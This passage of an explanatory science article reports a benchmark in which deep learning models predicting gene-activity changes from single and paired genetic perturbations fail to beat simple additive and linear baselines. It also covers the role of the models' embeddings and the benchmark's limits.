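where **y** is the list of measured gene activities on a logarithmic scale. This, too, is the parallelogram rule. Suppose that a third gene has a log activity of 5 in untreated cells, 6 after a change to A and 7 after a change to B. The prediction for both changes is 6 + 7 − 5 = 8. With logarithms to base 2, this means that A doubles the gene's activity, B quadruples it, and the two together raise it eightfold.

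All seven models had substantially larger errors than this formula, even though they had trained on 62 pairs and the formula uses none. One reason the formula is hard to beat is that most genes behave additively. Across the effects of the 124 pairs on 1,000 genes, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found clear departures from additivity in only about 4% of the 124,000 cases. None of the deep models predicted these exceptions better than a baseline that assumes no change at all. The models rarely predicted that two changes would strengthen each other, and even more rarely did so correctly.

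The second experiment tested the models on changes to single genes that were never altered in the training data. The parallelogram rule cannot be used here because the offset has not been measured. The simplest baseline predicts the average result of all the changes in the training data. Another represents each gene by a vector with few dimensions and fits a linear formula that combines the vectors of the altered gene and the measured gene. No deep model consistently beat either baseline.

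The failure may lie partly in how these models use their embeddings. When Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues put the learned vectors from three of the models into the linear formula, the formula did as well as or better than two of the complete models. But the learned vectors did not consistently beat vectors computed directly from the training data. The most accurate predictions came from vectors based on similar experiments in another cell line, so for this task, relevant experiments were more useful than a large amount of general cell data.

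The benchmark has only four datasets, all from cancer cells, but *Systema* reports a similar result on ten datasets, where simple averages did about as well as three established models. Performance also depends on how researchers score the predictions. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that foundation models do better on some newer measures and describes the question as still open.
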